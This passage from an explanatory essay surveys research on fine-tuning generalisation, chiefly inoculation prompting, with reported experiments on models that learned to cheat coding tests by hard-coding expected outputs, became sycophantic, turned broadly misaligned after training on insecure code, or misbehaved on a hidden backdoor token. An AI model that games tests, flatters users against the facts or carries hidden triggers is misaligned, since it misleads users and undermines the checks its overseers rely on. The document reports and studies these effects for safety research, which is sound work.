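Models can also use a source's track record when it is given in the prompt. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models the records of two fictional villagers who forecast the level of a river. One had been right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. All six models gave a new forecast more credence when the better forecaster endorsed it, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale. In five of them, much of this effect carried over to the forecaster's claims about hidden natural causes, such as what caused a fever, but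 hardly any carried over to claims about spirits. Guan notes that children also prefer informants who have been accurate before and limit that trust to certain subjects.

But in Pythia's training, a reliable source was one that agreed with the other training text. If all the answers in stage one had repeated the same popular myth, the tag that agreed with the myth would have become the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could gain credibility this way. A child who doubts an adult can try the toy without the first action and listen for music, but a model can't run that test during SFT. So the contrast is strongest as a point about access to the world, because models can be selective about sources but in these experiments could check them only against other text.

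### The same demonstration from a different demonstrator

There seems to be no published study that keeps the demonstrations fixed and changes only what the training prompt says about the teacher's expertise. Research on insecure code framed as teaching material comes close, but it changes the code's stated purpose rather than its author's stated skill.

The closest experiment on quirks is in *Story Imprinting* (2026). The researchers fine-tuned models on short stories about people helping one another, then checked whether the models picked up the characters' habits in ordinary chats. In one dataset, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The models mostly adopted the helpful characters' habit of talking about bees.

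In another experiment, some characters had a connection to an elite university such as Yale or Cambridge, and others to a less prestigious one. The stories mentioned the university, but it didn't affect the plot, and the characters were otherwise alike. The models picked up more quirks from the characters connected to elite universities and, in a separate test, more of their moral beliefs.

The paper attributes this to resemblance, although it looks like deference to status. On this account, a model adopts more from characters who are like the assistant it has learned to play. As evidence, the paper reports that models with a system prompt that made them unhelpful picked up more from the unhelpful characters. It also cites Slocum and colleagues' finding that credible sources had no special effect, while acknowledging that their setting was somewhat different. A sharper test would give the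 model a persona from a less prestigious university. The model should then adopt more from the less prestigious characters if resemblance is the explanation, but still adopt more from the Yale characters if the explanation is deference.

Even then, having a degree from Yale isn't the same as knowing how to do the task. A company could test the effect of task experience by fine-tuning three copies of a model on the same support answers with different training prompts. One prompt would attribute the answers to the most experienced agent, another to a trainee on their first day, and the third would include an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The sign-off "Cheers" would have to appear in only some of the answers, because every copy would quickly learn a sign-off that appeared in all of them. The company would then test each copy with all three prompts and with no description in the prompt.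 If the copy trained on the "expert" answers wrote "Cheers" more often than the others even without a description, the stated authority would have changed what it learned in general. If it did so only when the prompt mentioned the expert, it would have learned how that expert writes.

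## Asking for the unwanted feature in the training prompt

A company can also use the training prompt to ask for the habit it doesn't want, instead of describing who wrote the answers. Suppose it adds "End your reply with Cheers." to every training prompt, fine-tunes the model on the same thousand answers, and leaves the line out when real customers write in. This method, called inoculation prompting, often works, even though the model is trained to produce the habit the company wants to avoid.

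Two groups published the method in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Both added the request without changing the responses. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put it in the system prompt. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) put it in the user's message, because early tests suggested that this did less damage to the model's abilities.

### Spanish answers in capital letters

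Tan and colleagues had a model rewrite the worked answers to short mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also answered everyday questions in Spanish and in capitals. The researchers then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish." added to the prompts. When they tested the resulting model without that line, it answered in English, still often in capitals, although the training data contained no English answers. When the added line asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary lettering.

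The results were clearer with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, tested with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant. Be concise." After training with the instruction about Spanish, 75% of its answers were in English capitals. After training with the instruction about capitals, 96% were in Spanish without capitals. When "Be concise" was removed from the test prompt, the first figure fell to 35% and the second rose to 100%. So small details of the test prompt can affect how much of the wanted habit appears.

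### Cheating code and flattery

Wichers and colleagues tested whether a model could learn something useful from flawed demonstrations without also learning the flaw. In one experiment, they trained the base version of Qwen2-7B, which had received only general training, on Python problems that each came with a visible test case. Every answer in the training data cheated by returning the value the test expected. If the test checked that a function turned 3 into 6, for instance, the answer returned 6.

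One of the added instructions asked for code that would "only work on the provided test case, and fail on all other inputs". Models trained with such instructions wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than models trained without them. With two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems than it had before training, even though every training example contained a cheating solution. The researchers think it could still learn proper syntax and how to follow instructions from these solutions.

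Another experiment used problems about greatest common divisors. In the training data, the user always suggested the right answer, and the response praised the user, agreed and worked through the solution. Google's Gemma 2B learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Most training prompt instructions that told the model the user was right reduced this sycophancy, but they usually also made it slightly less accurate on the same kind of problem.

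The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Training with instructions to praise the user reduced praise, but the model still agreed with wrong answers. In this case, inoculation seems to have affected only the feature that the instruction named.

The other two experiments used restaurant reviews and replies to Reddit posts. In the review data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score, so a model could use ambiance as a shortcut. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy that Llama 3 8B lost by learning this shortcut. In the Reddit data, four of five training instructions to be unpleasant led to less toxic replies than the simpler method of training normally and asking for good behaviour only at test time.

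Unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", worked much less well. An instruction that named shoe size instead of ambiance also worked much less well for the restaurant reviews. The benefit therefore can't come only from using different prompts in training and testing.

### Emergent misalignment and code for teaching

Inoculation can also reduce emergent misalignment. In the best-known case of such misalignment, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to express anti-human views in unrelated conversations.

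Tan and colleagues tried to prevent this in GPT-4.1 with three datasets. One contained insecure code, another contained examples of cheating on tasks, and the third contained unusual but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for "out-of-tune recorder solos". Even training on the third caused some misalignment. The researchers added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for all three. They then asked each model eight open questions without that line, collected 100 answers to each, and had another model judge them. Misaligned answers became much rarer with all three datasets.

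The inoculated models still wrote insecure code when asked for code. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because the instruction described general malice rather than insecure coding. To prevent both, a developer would presumably need to request malice and insecure code in the training prompt.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong instruction reduced misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which the method cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% after a model had become misaligned by learning to cheat for reward during reinforcement learning.

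Betley and colleagues had already found a related effect in a control experiment. They kept the insecure code but changed the user's messages to request it for teaching purposes, so that it was now what a helpful assistant might reasonably write. Models trained on these conversations didn't become broadly misaligned.

Tan and colleagues argue that the teaching request works as an inoculation prompt. Models trained with it still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without it. Given a similar system prompt, "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", they also gave misaligned answers to a small share of unrelated questions. The original model gave none with the same prompt, which doesn't ask for anything harmful. So the teaching request had not prevented all of the misalignment.

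### Why asking for a trait weakens it

Both groups propose that the instruction makes the trait easier to predict, so training changes the model less, as in the earlier calculation for "Cheers".

Wichers and colleagues extend the idea to whole traits with a simple equation. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_{\text{before}} + k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{asked}})$$

Here $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ measure how strongly the model shows the trait without the instruction, before and after training. $T_{\text{data}}$ measures how strongly the demonstrations show it, and $T_{\text{asked}}$ measures how strongly the untrained model shows it when given the instruction. The factor $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction.

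Suppose we measure flattery from 0 to 100. The model starts at 10 and the demonstrations are at 80, so ordinary training would take it to 80. We add an instruction that gets the untrained model to flatter at 70, and assume $k$ is 0.9. Training has to add only 10 points when the instruction is present, so the model ends at 19 without the instruction. An instruction that gets the untrained model only to 30 would leave it at 55. One that gets it to 90, above the demonstrations, would leave it at 1, because training would teach the model to flatter less.

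The equation implies that developers can compare instructions before fine-tuning by checking how well each one elicits the trait from the original model. Across four settings, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how well an instruction elicited a trait and how well it inoculated against it. The check is therefore useful for screening instructions, though it doesn't reliably identify the best one.

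An experiment by Tan and colleagues is better evidence that the model's expectations matter. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when its system prompt was "You are Alice." and Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They then fine-tuned it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice." Afterwards, it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same fine-tuning made the model speak German as Bob too. The words "You are Alice." have nothing to do with German, so their effect must have come from what the model had learned to expect.

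Wichers and colleagues point out that some instructions protected the base version of Qwen2-7B from learning to cheat on its tests, even though none made it cheat before training. This doesn't fit the equation neatly, because an instruction that elicits no cheating should have no effect. Perhaps the model learned to connect the instruction with cheating early in training, and the instruction then made the remaining examples easier to predict. Unrelated instructions did much worse, so the instruction's meaning seems to have mattered even for a model that didn't yet follow it.

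### Is this explaining away?

The mechanism resembles the account of rational imitation in infants, in which a woman's occupied hands explain why she lit the lamp with her head. A model told to speak Spanish will do so whether or not it usually speaks Spanish, so a Spanish answer is poor evidence about which language it should use in general. Tan and colleagues also use the phrase "explaining away". They suggest that insecure code looks malicious to the model, and that an instruction to be malicious explains the code without any general change in the model's character.

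But an inoculation prompt apparently doesn't have to fit the training data the way an explanation has to fit what it explains. Tan and colleagues also tested inoculation against subliminal learning. They trained GPT-4.1 (the student) on about 30,000 lists of numbers generated by a copy of the model (the teacher) that was prompted to love owls. The share of the student's answers that named the owl as its favourite animal rose from about 10% to 25%. Adding "You love owls" to the training prompts prevented this rise, as we might expect. If the added prompt is the same as the teacher's, the student starts with exactly the teacher's probabilities, so on average it has nothing to learn from the lists.

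However, a prompt about hating owls also worked, while one about loving birds didn't. The numbers were written by a model that loves owls, so a prompt about hating them doesn't explain the numbers. Tan and colleagues suggest that training had made the word "owl" more prominent, and that any prompt mentioning owls could account for this prominence. They describe these results as preliminary, and Blank and colleagues' objection to the theory of entangled tokens also applies to this explanation.

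The experiment with code for teaching shows another difference. An infant who decides that the woman used her head only because her hands were occupied has nothing more to learn about the lamp. A model that had fully explained the insecure code as teaching material should likewise behave normally when someone mentions a class, but mentioning one brought back some of the misalignment. The training loss only rewards predicting the response, whether or not the model works out why it is appropriate, and one way to predict it is to learn the bad behaviour together with the context in which it appears.

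### Removing a trait or tying it to a prompt

The most serious objection to inoculation prompting is that it may hide a trait instead of preventing it. If conditionalization has tied the misbehaviour to the training prompt, a test with a different prompt will show little of it.

Riché and colleagues tested three sets of inoculated models for such hidden behaviour. They asked the standard emergent-misalignment questions with system prompts that resembled the training instruction but didn't ask for harm. One negated the instruction ("You are not a malicious, evil assistant"), another copied only its structure ("You are a surprising, mysterious assistant"), and a third used some of its words in a remark about good and evil. They also tried prompts related to the subject of the training data, such as work at an adventure sports shop. All four kinds of prompt brought back misaligned answers. By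 analogy, a company that had inoculated its model against "Cheers" might find that telling the model not to write "Cheers" made it use the word again.

The problem also occurs with learned tokens. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught models a special token for quarantined behaviour and used it in the training prompts. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with an English synonym often still elicited misaligned answers, although the effect varied widely in strength between training runs.

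Conditionalization probably isn't the whole explanation. In experiments by Tan, Wichers and their colleagues, unrelated instructions usually worked less well than relevant ones, but they should have worked about equally well if the prompt were only a trigger. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also reports that some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, although a purely conditional trait should have returned in full.

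Wichers and colleagues' estimates of $k$ seem to support the same conclusion, but they come from training and test prompts that differed very little. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on responses with various combinations of traits and found that $k$ was usually close to 1, so nearly all of what the model learned carried over to prompts without the instruction. We would expect most of it to carry over, since the training prompt might end with "Write a playful response" and the test prompt with "Write a response". We can't infer from these estimates how much would carry over if the prompts differed more.

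One possible remedy is to also train the model on prompts that include the instruction. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests this by collecting an inoculated model's answers to prompts without the instruction, then training the model to give the same answers when the instruction is present. This directly counters the rule that the model should behave badly when given the instruction.

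### Keeping the wanted trait

Inoculation can also prevent a model from learning something useful. In one of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, the training responses were empathetic and playful, and the researchers wanted to keep only the empathy. An instruction to be playful prevented the model from learning either trait. Inoculation worked better in another experiment, where the responses were playful and brief. With an instruction to be brief, the model learned nearly as much playfulness as it did with ordinary training and almost none of the brevity.

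The equation explains the difference. Asking for playfulness also makes the untrained model more empathetic, so $T_{\text{asked}}$ rises for both traits and training can add little to either. Conditionalization can cause a similar loss. If every training example has the same instruction, the wanted trait may also come to depend on that instruction.

One refinement is to add the instruction only to the examples that show the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. With ordinary training, GPT-4.1 answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the prompts for the Spanish half only, the model reliably spoke French.

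That dataset was easy to divide because each answer showed only one of the two traits. Dividing a dataset is harder when nearly every example combines the wanted and unwanted traits, as with correct support answers that nearly all end in "Cheers". Deleting the examples with the unwanted trait would then remove most of the useful data. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) designed stratified inoculation prompting for this situation in *Don't Inoculate Everything*.

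The method requires a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. If 500 of 10,000 training examples are clean, the researchers would show each of them five times to fill 2,500 of the 10,000 places, and fill the other 7,500 with mixed examples. The mixed examples get the inoculation prompt, while the clean ones get various other prompts, including neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negations of the inoculation prompt. The model is therefore trained on good behaviour with some of the prompts that might otherwise bring back the bad behaviour.

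Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested the stratified method on six pairs of traits, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one pair, the model was supposed to learn French but not capital letters, and in another, technical vocabulary but not harmful financial advice. In all six pairs, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour under prompts that didn't ask for it. On average, it also preserved more of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation did. Emergent misalignment was lower in all three pairs that involved harmful advice.

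Repeating the clean examples accounted for only part of the improvement. When the researchers repeated the same examples just as often but gave every example the inoculation prompt, the results were better than with ordinary inoculation but worse than with the stratified method. The simpler selective approach repeated nothing and gave the clean examples a standard "helpful assistant" prompt. It worked better on average than inoculating every example, but when the unwanted trait was a poetic style, it made that trait more common. Using varied prompts for the clean examples reduced the unwanted behaviour further.

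Someone has to decide which examples are clean. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that treating mixed examples as clean substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, while treating clean examples as mixed had little effect. A company that isn't sure about an example should therefore inoculate it. This could leave very few clean examples, but repeating a clean set that made up 5% of the data worked about as well as having 25% or 50% of the data clean without repetition.

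The clean examples also have to show the wanted behaviour. In the test with French and capital letters, when the researchers used clean answers that showed neither trait, the model used French hardly more than it had before training. They introduced labelling errors at random, whereas a real classifier might consistently miss the subtlest cases. A classifier that missed one kind of harmful advice would pair those examples with ordinary prompts, where they would do the most damage.

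The stratified method doesn't stop a model from showing the unwanted trait when someone explicitly asks for it. To reduce this, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced some of the mixed responses under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. Unwanted behaviour under that prompt fell roughly in proportion to the share they replaced, so replacing half left about half of it.

### Traits that nobody has named

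A developer can't ask for a trait without knowing about it. Nobody at OpenAI could have written an instruction to mention goblins before someone noticed the models mentioning them. Wichers and colleagues list this requirement among the main limitations of their method. Their way of comparing instructions also depends on knowing the trait, because it requires measuring it.

A broad instruction can help if the developer at least knows what kind of problem to expect. The training prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" reduced the misalignment caused by the data about unusual tastes, though that data contained nothing malicious.

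Tan and colleagues also tested a training instruction against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Their dataset had 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a secret token in the user's message, and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The instruction described an assistant that was malicious "only when an unusual token is in the user prompt". It greatly reduced the misalignment that the token caused, even though it didn't identify the token. An instruction that mentioned only malice was much less effective, so a developer would still have to suspect a backdoor.

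Broad instructions are also unreliable. The prompt about birds failed to prevent a preference for owls, and "You are evil" was much less effective against emergent misalignment than "You are malicious".

A developer who isn't sure whether the training data contain the unwanted behaviour might reasonably add an instruction asking for it as a precaution. Wichers and colleagues tested this on data with none of the behaviour and found no significant loss of performance on the tasks they were training for. But in one of two further tests, the model became worse at following instructions in general. The method also made two of six models more likely to misbehave when asked, and preliminary experiments suggested that its protection may weaken with longer training.

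### Adapters and concept ablation

Some traits are easy to name but impossible to elicit, because the model refuses the request or doesn't have the necessary ability. Riché and colleagues therefore replaced the instruction with a LoRA adapter. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach it to the original model and freeze it, then train a second adapter on data that shows both the wanted and unwanted traits.
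3. Remove the first adapter and keep the second.

The model trains as $W + A + B$, where $W$ is the original parameters, $A$ is the first adapter and $B$ is the second, but users get $W + B$. Because $A$ already supplies the unwanted trait, training pushes $B$ less toward producing it. Inoculation prompting works on the same principle, but here no user prompt can restore $A$.

In one test, the training answers were in French, written in a cipher that shifted the letters of each word. The goal was to teach the model French but not the cipher. No instruction could get the original model to write in this cipher, and inoculation prompting did not stop it from learning the cipher. With the adapter, the model learned to write some French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it saw no ordinary French words during this training. The adapter also reduced hate speech in a model that refused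 to produce it on request.

The content of the adapter mattered. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect, and one trained on a different trait worked much less well than one trained on the right trait. The examples used to train the first adapter could come from a completely different source, so a developer could make one adapter for a common problem and reuse it.

The simplest version produced no new triggers in the three sets of models where inoculation prompting had produced many. An automated search for harmful prompts didn't find any either. But this version preserved less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Two other versions use gates, which learn during training how strongly to apply the first adapter. They preserved more of the wanted trait, but some triggers returned. On average over nine tests, the three versions did better than the existing methods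 at preserving the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one, but the margins of error were too wide to show how large the advantage is.

Concept ablation fine-tuning takes the opposite approach. Instead of supplying the unwanted trait during training, it prevents the model from using it. Researchers first find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to an unwanted concept. If $h$ is the model's list of activations at some point and $v$ is that direction, with length 1, they replace $h$ during training with

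$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (0, 1)$, then $h' = (3, 0)$. The part of the activations that represents the concept is now always zero, so training can't reduce the loss by making the model rely on it and has to fit the data some other way.

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* reports that ablating the directions for unwanted concepts during fine-tuning cut misaligned responses tenfold, without changing the training data or hurting performance on the task it taught. The method doesn't require an instruction or examples of the unwanted trait, but someone still has to decide which concepts are unwanted and find their directions.

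In the nine tests by Riché and colleagues, concept ablation had a worse trade-off on average than either adapters or inoculation prompting. This may be partly because the tests were harder in one respect, since a model had to carry a wanted habit, such as speaking French, into new situations without also carrying over an unwanted one. When the aim is only to stop bad code from causing wider misalignment, a method can do well by limiting how far anything spreads beyond the training task.
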